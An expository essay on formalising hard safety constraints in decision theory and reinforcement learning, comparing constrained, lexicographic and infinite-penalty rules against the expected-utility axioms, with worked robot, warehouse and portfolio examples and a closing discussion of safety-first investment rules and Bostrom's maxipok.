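Bowling and colleagues approach constraints through reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to maximise a numerical reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues show that the hypothesis holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step if and only if preferences satisfy the four axioms and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one step to the next. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who writes down such a reward therefore forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate.

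A constrained MDP has a main reward to maximise and one or more further rewards whose expected totals must reach given levels. Bowling and colleagues' example has four possible histories. LL and RL each have a main reward of 1 and a constraint reward of −1. LR has 0 and −1, and RR has 0 and 1. The expected constraint reward must be at least zero.

Compare LL with a fair coin toss between RL and RR. The coin toss has an expected constraint reward of 0 and is allowed, while LL has −1 and isn't, so the coin toss is better. Now mix each of them half and half with RR:

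| Option | Expected main reward | Expected constraint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between RL and RR | 0.5 | 0 |
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| Coin toss, mixed with RR | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| LL, mixed with RR | 0.5 | 0 |

Both mixtures are allowed, and the one containing LL has the higher main reward, so the preference reverses. This reversal violates independence more severely than the ties under the pass-or-fail rule do.

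Bowling and colleagues' continuity example treats RR as an option that breaks the constraint, but RR has a constraint reward of 1 and so meets it. The argument works if LR is used as the option that breaks the constraint. The best option is then the coin toss between RL and RR, the middle one is a coin toss between LR and RR, and the worst is LR. Any mixture of the best and the worst that gives LR some weight has a negative constraint reward, so it ranks below the middle option.

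Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows how such reversals affect policies. A system starts in a left or a right state, and only its first step counts. In the left state, moving right earns a main reward of 1 and a constraint reward of −1, while staying put earns 0 of each. In the right state, the system earns 1 of each. The expected constraint reward must again be at least zero.

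If the system starts on the left with probability 0.75, the best policy moves right from there with probability 1/3, since 0.25 − 0.75 · 1/3 = 0. If it always starts on the left, the best policy never moves. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how likely the system was to start on the right, because starting there offsets violations on the left. No weighted sum of the two rewards makes moving with probability 1/3 the only best policy. If the constraint reward has weight λ, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so one of them is better unless λ = 1, when they are equally good.

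### Why p = 1 is a special constraint

The reversal in Bowling and colleagues' example is possible because RR does better than the constraint requires, which makes up for LL's shortfall. When the requirement is p = 1, no policy can exceed it, so mixing a non-compliant policy with another never produces a compliant one.

At p = 1, mixing two policies with a third can turn a strict preference between them into a tie under the constrained rule, but can't reverse it. Suppose L is at least as good as M, and each is mixed with N in the same proportions. If N is non-compliant, both mixtures are too, so they tie. If N is compliant, the mixture with L complies exactly when L does, and likewise for M. If both comply, averaging with N preserves the order of their secondary utilities. Either way, the mixture with L is at least as good as the mixture with M.

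Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, call this one-way form of independence "consistency". They illustrate it with a version of the constrained rule in which non-compliant policies aren't all ranked equally. Let E be an event of unacceptable risk. The value of a lottery is its ordinary expected utility if E has probability zero, and βe^q if E has probability q > 0. β must be lower than every ordinary utility. It must also be negative so that a larger q gives a lower value, though the paper doesn't state this condition.

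This ranking places less risky policies above riskier ones even when all of them carry some risk, but it still breaks full independence. If two safe runs have different utilities and we mix each with the same risky run in the same proportion, both mixtures have the same q and therefore the same value, even though one safe run is better than the other. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the ranking also violates the indifferent-mixture version of continuity.

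Breaking those last ties by secondary expected utility restores full independence and gives the lexicographic rule. So whether a constrained ranking breaks independence depends only on how it treats policies that don't meet the requirement. Leaving those policies uncompared would break completeness.

When at least one available policy has p = 1, the way a rule treats policies with p < 1 doesn't affect the choice. The lexicographic rule narrows the options to those with p = 1, then picks the policy with the highest v. The constrained rule picks the same policy, or the same set of tied policies. The lexicographic rule satisfies independence, so no one can tell from these choices that the constrained rule violates it. Shakerinava and colleagues give a path-planning example in which a constraint that allows no time in a dangerous region selects the same path as a lexicographic objective.

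They also contrast constrained MDPs, which break both axioms, with lexicographic MDPs, which break only continuity. An optimal policy for a constrained MDP may have to randomise and may depend on where the system is likely to start, as in Szepesvári's example. In a finite lexicographic MDP with discounted rewards, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. The contrast is accurate for constraints in general, but too pessimistic for "never" specifications at p = 1. There, a designer can delete every action that might lead to a violation, as the checking algorithm does, and then maximise the discounted secondary reward. What remains is an ordinary MDP, so it has a deterministic optimal policy that is the same for every starting state from which compliance is possible.

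### Consistency over time

Independence also bears on whether an optimal plan stays optimal after part of it has been carried out. It does in an ordinary MDP but may not under a constraint, as Haviv showed with an example in 1996. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses that example.

Haviv's example requires that the expected share of time spent in certain bad states not exceed 12.5%. With probability one half, the system ends up in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and earns nothing. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where action a leads to a region that earns $10 a step, and action b leads to one that earns $20 a step with 10% of the time in bad states. A plan to choose b has an expected share of 0.5 · 20% + 0.5 · 10% = 15%, which exceeds the limit, so the best permitted plan is to choose a. But for a system that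 starts at y, b meets the limit and earns twice as much.

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is still optimal at y if the limit there is changed to 5% to account for the part of the allowance used by the other branch. They suspect that this wouldn't satisfy Haviv. A system that has reached y will never enter the other region, yet the 20% there rules out b. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead avoids the problem with a "risk-to-go" that makes the optimal policy consistent over time, and applies it to Haviv's example.

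With a requirement of p = 1, there is no allowance to use up. Suppose a policy has p = 1, and let E be any event that happens with probability q > 0, such as the robot reaching a particular aisle. Let p₁ be the probability of satisfying φ given that E happens, and p₂ the probability given that it doesn't. Then, for q below 1,

qp₁ + (1 − q)p₂ = 1.

Neither p₁ nor p₂ can exceed 1, so both equal 1. A policy that meets the requirement at the start therefore still meets it after every event of positive probability. In Chong and colleagues' terms, the change in the constraint at a reachable state is always zero.

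The policy also remains optimal after E. Suppose another continuation after E had p = 1 and a secondary expected utility higher by d. A plan that switched to it if E happened would still have p = 1 overall, since q · 1 + (1 − q) · 1 = 1, and its secondary expected utility at the start would be higher by qd, so the original policy would not have been optimal. The constrained rule therefore gives no reason to later revise a policy it selected at the start, provided the model is right.

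The argument doesn't cover events of probability zero, such as an endless run of heads. In a finite model this makes no practical difference, because every finite history that can occur has positive probability.

Planning backwards from the end works for a similar reason. One-way independence guarantees that improving one branch of a decision tree can't make the whole plan worse. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that this weaker condition is enough for an optimal policy to exist in tree-shaped problems, even without continuity or full independence.

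### Where the failure of independence shows

The ties become visible when no available policy has p = 1. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a robot's brakes have already failed, in which case it will hit someone whatever it does. Before finding out, its designer has to choose whether the robot will follow Fast, Slow or Crash if the brakes work. Including the chance of brake failure, p is 0.99 for Fast, 0.99 for Slow and 0 for Crash.

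The pass-or-fail rule ranks all three policies as equally unacceptable, and so does the constrained rule if it does not distinguish among non-compliant policies. Both rules then permit the designer to choose Crash, which turns a 1% chance of a collision into a certainty. If the designer later learned that the brakes worked, both rules would exclude Crash. Colaço Carr and colleagues' version of the constrained rule excludes Crash from the start, but ranks Fast and Slow equally until the designer learns whether the brakes work. The lexicographic rule ranks Fast first both before and after the designer learns this.

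## What measure of utility is left when continuity is dropped?

The lexicographic rule violates only continuity, and it still ranks policies by expected values, but it uses two, p and v, instead of one. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that every ranking that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence works in much the same way. Each outcome has a vector of utilities, which is an ordered list of real numbers, and a lottery's vector is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' vectors. The ranking compares lotteries' vectors lexicographically, with higher numbers better. If continuity also holds, one coordinate is enough, which gives ordinary expected utility.

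In the warehouse example, Fast has the vector (1, 20), Slow has (1, 10) and Crash has (0, 0). A half-and-half mixture of Fast and Crash has (0.5, 10), so it ranks below Slow.

Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that shows where the coordinates come from. With three outcomes, two probabilities fix the third, so each lottery is a point in a plane. If L ≻ M, the step from M to L is an improvement, and by independence it is an improvement wherever it starts. The directions of improvement form a convex cone, and some line through the origin has the whole cone on one side of it or on the line itself. The first utility measures how far a step moves away from that line. Continuity rules out improvements along the line, but without it there may be some, such as shifting probability from Slow to Fast, which leaves p unchanged. A second utility has to rank these steps. Each new utility covers a space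 with at least one dimension fewer than the last, so a ranking over n outcomes never needs more than n − 1 coordinates.

### How much the numbers mean

Ordinary utilities are unique up to a choice of zero and unit. Utility vectors leave more freedom. Two vector utilities u and u′ represent the same ranking exactly when u′ = Au + b, where b is any vector and A is a lower-triangular matrix (all entries above the diagonal are zero) with positive entries on the diagonal. With two coordinates, this means

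u₁′ = a₁u₁ + b₁ and u₂′ = ku₁ + a₂u₂ + b₂,

where a₁ and a₂ are positive and k can be any real number. The term ku₁ is harmless because the second coordinate matters only when two lotteries have the same u₁, and then the term adds the same amount to both.

If k = −1000 and nothing else changes, the second coordinates of Fast, Slow and Crash go from 20, 10 and 0 to −980, −990 and 0. Crash now has the highest second coordinate, but it still ranks last because of its first coordinate. The gap between Fast and Slow stays at 10, while the gap between Fast and Crash goes from 20 to −980.

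Differences in secondary utility therefore have meaning only between lotteries with the same first coordinate, where they behave like ordinary utility differences. For example, suppose one policy has p = 1 and moves 20 parcels an hour, while another has p = 0.999 and moves 500. Their second coordinates differ by 480, but adding 480,000p to every second coordinate makes both 480,020, and adding a larger multiple of p gives the first policy the higher second coordinate. The second policy still moves 480 more parcels an hour, but the ranking doesn't determine how much utility those parcels add when p also changes.

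### How many coordinates a ranking needs

Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite number of coordinates for any set of outcomes. That is too strong, because an infinite set of outcomes may require infinitely many, as Blume and colleagues note. Suppose a designer has an endless list of hazards, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. If the designer first minimises the probability of h₁, then breaks ties by the probability of h₂, then by that of h₃, and so on, each hazard needs its own coordinate.

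Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, determines which infinite hierarchies are possible if independence also holds for infinite mixtures. His axiom, countable independence, concerns two lists of lotteries, L₁, L₂, … and M₁, M₂, …, where each Lᵢ is at least as good as Mᵢ. If both lists are mixed with the same probabilities, the mixture of the Lᵢ must be at least as good as the mixture of the Mᵢ, and strictly better if at least one Lᵢ with positive probability is strictly better than Mᵢ.

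Russell proves that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies this axiom exactly when it has an expected utility representation whose values are lexicographically ordered sequences of numbers between −1 and 1. Ordinal numbers index the entries of each sequence, so a sequence can continue after infinitely many entries, but any two different sequences still have a first entry where they differ. The theorem covers lotteries over countably many outcomes. Applying it to a policy that spreads its probability over uncountably many runs requires grouping the runs into countably many kinds, for example by how many parcels the robot delivers before a collision.

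The designer's list of hazards is compatible with countable independence because it has a most serious hazard, h₁. Countable independence rules out an endless list of catastrophes c₁, c₂, c₃, … in which each is infinitely worse than the one before. Suppose the mixture L yields c₁ with probability 1/2, c₂ with probability 1/4, and so on. For every n, L carries some chance of cₙ₊₁, which is infinitely worse than cₙ, so L is worse than cₙ. Replacing every cₙ in the mixture with L therefore makes each outcome worse, and by countable independence the new mixture is worse than L. But a mixture of L with itself is L, and L can't be worse than itself.

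A similar argument rules out finite utilities that grow without limit. In the St. Petersburg game, a player wins 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 1/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected utility is infinite, so the game is better than any of its prizes, and replacing each prize with the game leads to the same contradiction. Someone with a hard safety requirement can therefore satisfy countable independence only if the secondary utility is bounded, even if the number of parcels is unbounded. Giving safety strict priority does not itself conflict with countable independence. Russell concludes that countable independence avoids the St. Petersburg problem but not Pascal's wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite cost.

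### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the number of coordinates, but Shakerinava and colleagues give conditions under which two are enough. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all lotteries, but require continuity only among safe ones. They also assume that some safe outcome is better than another, and that the Safety First axiom described earlier holds, with its infinitely bad outcome called o†.

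Here [α, L] denotes a lottery that yields the safe lottery L with probability α and o† otherwise. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that [α, L] is at least as good as [β, M] exactly when either α > β, or α = β and L ≿ M. The preference between L and M therefore matters only when the two probabilities of safety are equal.

Suppose α = 0.9 and β = 0.6. Both lotteries have at least a 0.1 chance of o†, and by independence this shared part can't affect their order. Removing it leaves a comparison between L and a lottery that yields M with probability 2/3 and o† with probability 1/3. L is safe and the other lottery isn't, so L is better by Safety First. If α and β are equal and positive, removing the shared chance of o† leaves a comparison between L and M.

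The utility vectors are then simple. A safe outcome x gets (0, u(x)), where u is an ordinary utility function, and o† gets (−1, 0). Averaging gives

[α, L] ↦ (α − 1, αu(L)).

Take a lottery with a 1/3 chance of o†, a 1/2 chance of a safe outcome worth 8 and a 1/6 chance of a safe outcome worth 12. Its vector is

1/3 · (−1, 0) + 1/2 · (0, 8) + 1/6 · (0, 12) = (−1/3, 6).

Given that the outcome is safe, the two values have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, so the expected utility given safety is 9. The second coordinate is 6, which is 9 times the safety probability, 2/3. Shakerinava and colleagues describe this coordinate in their main text as expected utility given safety, but the formula in their proof also multiplies by the safety probability. This factor makes no difference when comparing two equally safe lotteries, but it matters when lotteries are mixed. A half-and-half mixture of this lottery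 with the outcome worth 8 has a second coordinate of 7, the average of 6 and 8. Dividing 7 by the mixture's safety probability, 5/6, gives an expected utility given safety of 8.4, whereas the average of 9 and 8 is 8.5.

These conditions also make all unsafe outcomes equally bad. A robot that hits someone immediately and one that hits someone after moving 500 parcels both get (−1, 0). Two policies with the same p therefore tie even if one causes bruises and the other deaths. A designer who wants to distinguish them can give violating runs different second coordinates. The resulting ranking still satisfies Hausner's three axioms, but not Safety First, because a small chance of a deadly collision then ranks above the certainty of a mild one.

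### Rewards and policies over time

To apply their theorem to decision processes, Shakerinava and colleagues treat an outcome as a sequence of events and add an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, putting the same event before each lottery over later events either preserves the preference order of those lotteries or makes them all equally good. An event of the second kind effectively ends the run, because nothing after it matters.

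Let e be an event that neither ends the run nor causes a disaster, and let τ be what follows. Then

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ)).

Here r(e) is the reward for e, and γ(e) is a positive multiplier on later rewards. Since u₁ is the probability of safety minus one, 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose r(e) = 10 and γ(e) = 0.5, and the rest of the run is safe with probability 0.9 and has a second coordinate of 20. The vector for the whole run is then (−0.1, 0.9 · 10 + 0.5 · 20) = (−0.1, 19). The reward of 10 adds only 9 because there is a 0.1 probability that a later disaster cancels it.

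Every finite lexicographic MDP with discounting has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A stationary policy chooses each action from the current state alone. To prove that such an optimal policy exists, Shakerinava and colleagues find the actions that achieve the best first coordinate, delete all others, and then maximise the next coordinate in the smaller model.

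The proof requires a discount factor below one in every coordinate, but the safety coordinate in the reward equation has a factor of exactly one. Discounting that coordinate would change what it measures. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a certain disaster at step 500 would have a weight of about 0.007, less than that of a 1% chance of disaster now.

For "never" specifications in a finite model, the result holds without discounting safety, as long as the secondary reward is discounted. On average, the remaining actions don't lower the best achievable probability of staying safe. A policy that uses only these actions therefore has no greater chance of disaster by any given time than the safest policy has of disaster ever happening.

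For "eventually" specifications, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a parcel. At each step it can wait and earn 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, or deliver and end the run. If it waits N steps and then delivers, it has p = 1 and earns 10(1 − 0.9ᴺ). Waiting one more step before delivering always earns more, but waiting forever gives p = 0. So neither the lexicographic rule nor the constrained rule has a best policy here.

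Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only problems where the objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. They offer no new algorithms and describe lexicographic optimisation as still difficult. Their rewards are meant to work in any environment. If the environment is known and fixed, a simpler, single-number reward may be enough.

### An infinite penalty instead of a vector

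A single number can replace the vector if infinite numbers are allowed. Hammond (1997), in *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, uses ordered fields, which are number systems, such as the real numbers, with the usual rules for arithmetic and order. Some larger ordered fields also contain infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The reciprocal of an infinitesimal is greater than every whole number, so it is infinite.

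Herzberg's *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (2009) proves a theorem about infinitely good outcomes that mirrors the result for o†. Suppose any chance of a prize is better than every lottery without it. Then a lottery that yields the prize with probability q and otherwise an ordinary lottery M has the utility vector (q, (1 − q)u(M)), or equivalently the single utility qI + (1 − q)u(M), where I is an infinite number. Even greater prizes can have utilities I², I³ and so on.

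With the sign reversed, a disaster has utility −I, and the lottery with vector (−1/3, 6) has utility −I/3 + 6. A lottery with a 0.34 chance of disaster and a second coordinate of a million has utility −0.34I + 1,000,000. The first lottery is better by I/150 − 999,994, which is still infinite.

This way of writing utilities also shows what has happened to continuity. Fast has utility 20, Slow has 10 and Crash has −I. A mixture of Fast and Crash that gives Crash weight δ is exactly as good as Slow if

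20(1 − δ) − Iδ = 10, so δ = 10/(I + 20).

So there is a point of indifference, but only at an infinitesimal δ. Ordinary continuity fails because it allows only real weights. Hammond derives an expected utility theorem, with utilities in the larger field, from the ordering and independence axioms and a form of continuity that allows infinitesimal weights.

The ranking doesn't determine which infinite number the penalty is. Replacing I with I + 1000 changes a policy's utility from (p − 1)I + v to (p − 1)I + v + 1000(p − 1). This is equivalent to adding 1000 times the first coordinate to the second, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

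Herzberg takes I from the hyperreal numbers, a very large field. Hammond considers that field unnecessarily complicated for decision theory and starts instead from the smallest field that contains the real numbers and one infinitesimal ε. Its members are ratios of polynomials in ε. A ratio is positive if it is positive whenever ε is replaced by a small enough positive real number. If I = 1/ε, any two lotteries therefore compare as they would under every large enough finite penalty, though how large the penalty must be depends on the pair.

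### Infinitesimal probabilities are different

In Hammond's main theorem, utilities are real numbers and only probabilities can be infinitesimal. Game theorists use such probabilities because a player may need to plan for a move that an opponent should, in theory, make with probability zero. Blume and colleagues describe a related approach with one utility function and a list of probability distributions, μ₀, μ₁ and so on. The decision maker compares expected utilities under μ₀ first and uses μ₁ only to break ties.

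Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, explains that a list of two distributions, μ₀ and μ₁, can be read roughly as the single distribution μ₀ + εμ₁, where ε is infinitesimal. He proves that lists of this kind and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent for ranking bets when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many states, infinitesimal probabilities are more general. In one of his examples, μ₀ gives two states a probability of one half each, and μ₁ gives the first state probability one. A bet that pays 1 in the first state is slightly better than a bet that pays 1 in the second, but any increase in the second bet's payoff makes it the better one.

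Neither approach creates a strict priority for safety. Suppose a disaster has a utility of −1000 and a probability of 0.001 under μ₀. The expected loss is 1, so a gain of 2 outweighs it. If the penalty were infinite, no finite gain could outweigh it.

An infinite penalty alone, like ranking by p, doesn't separate the program that always stops from the one that could toss heads forever, because the endless run has probability zero. Lexicographic probabilities can distinguish sure from almost-sure satisfaction. Someone who also gives the endless run a positive probability under μ₁ prefers the program that always stops, if the two are otherwise equally good.

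Combining the two can make trade-offs possible again. If the endless run has probability ε and violating the specification reduces utility by I = 1/ε, the expected loss is εI = 1. A gain of 2 in secondary utility would then justify using the program that might never stop. If the violation reduces utility by I² instead, the expected loss is I, and no finite gain can justify using that program.

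## Which safety-first rules put catastrophe risk ahead of everything else?

Economists have studied several "safety first" rules since the 1950s, all for investors who want above all to avoid ruin. Some consider only the risk of ruin, while others let an investor accept more of that risk for even the smallest gain, as long as the risk stays within a limit.

The four safety-first rules below all start from a disaster level d, such as the wealth below which a firm goes bankrupt. If W is the investor's final wealth, the specification φ is "W is at least d", and p is 1 − P(W < d). A. D. Roy published the first rule in 1952. Telser proposed a second in *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), and S. Kataoka added a third in 1963. Ding and Lu compare these three in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*. Hyung and de Vries give a fourth, lexicographic rule in *Portfolio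 Selection with Heavy Tails* (2005), which they credit to Roy and to a 1977 paper by Enrique Arzac and Vijay Bawa. In the table, δ is a cap on the probability of disaster, with 0 < δ < 1. The last two columns follow from the definitions, as shown below.

| Rule | Formula | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy | Minimise P(W < d) | Satisfies | Satisfies |
| Telser | Maximise E(W) subject to P(W < d) ≤ δ | Breaks | Breaks |
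| Kataoka | Choose the portfolio with the highest level k for which P(W < k) ≤ δ | Breaks | Breaks |
| Arzac and Bawa | Minimise P(W < d) until it is at most δ, then maximise E(W) | Breaks | Breaks |

The rules can disagree even about simple choices. Suppose an investor must put everything into one of four funds with normally distributed returns, a disaster is any return below zero, and δ is 5%.

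| Fund | Mean return | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Return exceeded with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 2% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Bonds | 5% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Blend | 8% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Shares | 12% | 10% | 11.5% | −4.4% |

Roy's rule selects Bills, Kataoka's selects Bonds, and Telser's selects Blend. Arzac and Bawa's rule also selects Blend, because three funds are safe enough and Blend has the highest mean of the three.

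### Roy's rule and its approximation

With exact probabilities, Roy's rule is the same as the probability rule, so it satisfies continuity even though its utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at d. Under this function, falling a dollar short of d is as bad as losing everything, and wealth beyond d adds no utility.

Roy wanted a rule for investors who know only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each portfolio. Chebyshev's inequality gives such investors an upper bound on the probability of disaster whenever μ is above d:

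P(W < d) ≤ σ²/(μ − d)².

Minimising this bound is the same as maximising (μ − d)/σ. If returns are normal, this also minimises the exact probability. If d is the riskless rate of return, the ratio is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance.

For other distributions, the approximation can favour the more dangerous investment. Suppose d is zero and one investment pays 2 or 100 with equal probability, so it never falls below d. Its mean is 51 and its standard deviation is 49, which gives a ratio of about 1.04. Another investment loses 1 with probability 0.1 and gains 10 otherwise. Its mean is 8.9 and its standard deviation is 3.3, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. The approximation selects the second investment because the possible payoff of 100 raises the first investment's standard deviation.

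The approximation also violates independence. Sure payoffs of 1 and 2 both have a bound of zero, so they tie. Mixing each half and half with a sure 3 gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.04, so the second mixture ranks strictly higher. Jansen et al. (2000) mention the use of Chebyshev's bound when explaining why people once regarded safety-first as impractical.

Even the exact rule doesn't always select the asset that looks safest on its own. Hyung and de Vries study assets with fat tails, where the probability of a loss greater than s shrinks only like a power of s. They show that for large but finite losses, a mixture can be safer than the asset with the thinner tail alone. In the limit of extreme losses, only the fattest tail counts, so an investor who minimises the risk of disaster holds only the thinner-tailed asset.

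Suppose two assets are independent, and the probabilities of losing more than s are about s⁻³ for stocks and s^(−3.5) for bonds. With a share w in stocks, under the conditions of their result, the probability of losing more than 10 units is approximately

w³ · 10⁻³ + (1 − w)^3.5 · 10^(−3.5).

The chance of disaster is about 3.2 in 10,000 with bonds alone and about 1.1 in 10,000 with 35% in stocks. The stocks and the bonds now each have to lose far more per unit invested to cause a disaster.

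Roy's rule sometimes has no best portfolio. Ding and Lu show that, without limits on short selling, the ratio version has none when d is at or above the mean return of the portfolio with the lowest variance. Ever larger positions then bring the ratio closer to a limit that no finite portfolio reaches. The runner in the snowball game had the same problem, since a smaller ε was always better.

### Telser's cap

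Telser's rule is a constrained rule with a threshold of 1 − δ for p. Operations researchers call such problems chance-constrained programming. The rule gives no priority to reducing the probability of disaster below the cap δ. With a cap of 5%, an investor who follows it would raise the chance of ruin from 1% to 4% for one extra cent of expected wealth, but would refuse to raise it from 5% to 5.1% for a billion dollars. Ding and Lu's formulas show that when investors can mix assets freely and a best portfolio exists, the portfolio Telser's rule selects has a probability of disaster of exactly δ.

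Arzac (1974) states in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* that a fixed cap on the probability of ruin violates both continuity and independence. Suppose the cap is 5%. A portfolio with a 5% chance of ruin and a mean of 10 then ranks above a riskless portfolio with a mean of 2. Mixing any amount of certain ruin into the first portfolio takes it over the cap, so every such mixture ranks below the riskless portfolio, which violates continuity.

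Choosing the highest mean under a cap on risk violates independence. For example, an option with a 1% risk and a mean of 10 meets the cap, while one with an 8% risk and a mean of 20 does not, so the first is preferred. Mixing each half and half with the riskless portfolio lowers the risks to 0.5% and 4%. Both mixtures meet the cap, with means of 6 and 11, so the preference reverses. As in Bowling and colleagues' example, the third option is safe enough to offset the second option's excess risk.

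Arzac also shows that a cap can select a portfolio that no expected-utility maximiser who cares only about mean wealth and the probability of ruin would choose. In his example, an investor divides money between two assets:

| Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.12 |

With a cap of 0.6, Telser's rule selects the middle portfolio. But a fair coin toss between the other two has the same probability of ruin, 0.55, and a higher mean, 1.005. Arzac uses a result of Harry Markowitz to show that an investor of this kind who accepts the axioms must maximise E(W) + c · P(ruin), where c is a fixed negative number. Whatever c is, the coin toss scores higher than the middle portfolio, so at least one of the two portfolios in the toss does too.

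Arzac concludes that anyone who accepts expected utility theory should not fix the cap on catastrophe risk in advance. He notes that advocates of chance constraints admit that the cap they choose may depend on how much expected wealth the investor must give up to meet it. An investor who adjusts the cap this way trades risk against wealth, and so doesn't give strict priority to avoiding catastrophe.

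### Kataoka's guaranteed level

Kataoka's rule fixes the probability δ of falling below a return level and maximises that level. It ranks portfolios by a quantile, as banks do with value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small fixed probability. With δ at 5%, the ranking doesn't depend on how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. An investment that pays 10 with probability 0.95 and ruins the investor otherwise ranks above a sure 9.

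The rule violates continuity. Suppose the best option pays 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so its level is 10. The middle option pays a sure 5, and the worst pays a sure 0. Any mixture of the best and worst options has more than a 5% chance of paying 0, so its level is 0 and it ranks below the sure 5.

It also breaks independence, sometimes by reversing a preference. An option that pays 100 with probability 0.96 and 0 otherwise has a level of 100, so it ranks above a sure 50. The ranking reverses if each is mixed half and half with an option that pays 200 with probability 0.92 and 0 otherwise. The mixture containing the sure 50 has a 4% chance of paying 0, so its level is 50, while the other has a 6% chance and a level of 0.

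If δ is zero, Kataoka's rule maximises the worst possible outcome, so it puts the worst case ahead of everything else, although the worst case is no longer a fixed disaster level.

### Arzac and Bawa's lexicographic rule

A cap may be lower than the risk of every available option, as it is in the fund example if the cap is 0.5%. Roumasset (2023), in *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers*, points out that chance-constrained programming then fails to rank the options, a serious defect in a business as risky as farming. Arzac and Bawa's rule avoids this problem. Hyung and de Vries's version ranks options first by a number, π, which equals 1 if the probability of disaster is at most the cap, δ, and 1 minus that probability otherwise. Expected wealth counts only when options have the same π. With a cap of 0.5%, this rule selects Bills because it has the lowest probability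 of disaster.

Roumasset applies an equivalent rule to rice farmers in the Philippines, where d is the income a family needs for essential expenses and urgent debts. A family whose income falls below d might have to sell its water buffalo, and without an animal to prepare the land, it could lose the farm. Roumasset argues that farmers could follow this rule by first discarding techniques that are too risky and then comparing the average profits of the rest. He says no known procedure would let them maximise expected utility. He also disputes the common belief that fear of loss keeps poor farmers from using fertiliser. Fertiliser makes profits more variable, but it also raises average profits, so it need not increase the chance of falling below d.

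Despite its name, the rule isn't a lexicographic expected utility when δ is above zero. Suppose the cap is 5%. An option with a 4% risk and a mean of 10 ranks above one with a 1% risk and a mean of 2, because both are safe enough. Mixing each half and half with an option that has a 10% risk gives risks of 7% and 5.5%. Neither mixture is safe enough, so the less risky one ranks higher, which reverses the original preference. The rule breaks continuity for the same reason as Telser's.

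If δ is zero, π equals p for every option, and the rule becomes the lexicographic rule, which violates only the continuity axiom. It is the only version considered here that gives strict priority to avoiding disaster at every level of risk and still takes anything else into account.

### Reaching the goal first, then saving time

Planning researchers arrived at similar rules through stochastic shortest path problems, in which a system has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The standard theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability one. If every policy has some chance of getting stuck, and a stuck system keeps incurring costs, then every policy has an infinite expected cost, and expected cost can't be used to rank them.

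Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch's *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012) proposes a rule that first maximises the probability of reaching the goal and then, among the policies that achieve this maximum, minimises the average cost of the runs that reach it. If one route delivers a parcel with probability 0.95 and takes an hour, while another delivers it with probability 0.949 and takes five minutes, the rule selects the hour-long route.

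The rule is lexicographic, so the only expected utility axiom it violates is continuity. Averaging costs over only the successful runs doesn't affect the ranking, because the rule compares costs only between policies with the same probability of success.

Other planners minimise expected cost subject to a temporal-logic specification. If the specification must hold with probability one, these planners follow the constrained rule. If it must hold with the highest probability that any available policy achieves, they make the same choices as they would under the lexicographic rule.

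Shakerinava and colleagues also mention an algorithm that allows each objective some slack, so that a policy can fall slightly short of the best value on one objective in order to do better on the next. Used to compare pairs of policies, a slack rule can even break transitivity. Suppose it ignores differences in p of up to 0.01, and three policies have these values:

| Policy | p | Parcels per hour |
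|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 10 |
| Brisk | 0.993 | 20 |
| Hasty | 0.986 | 30 |

Brisk beats Careful and Hasty beats Brisk, because p differs by only 0.007 in each case. But Careful beats Hasty, because p differs by 0.014 between them.

### Bostrom's rule

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that altruists should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, a rule he called "maxipok". An okay outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning a catastrophe that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

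Taken literally, Bostrom's maxipok rule is Roy's rule applied to the future of humanity. It satisfies all the axioms of expected utility, but it treats all futures without a catastrophe as equally good. Bostrom presents it as a rule of thumb, and it can approximate expected value well if the differences in value among those futures are small compared with the gap between any of them and a catastrophe.

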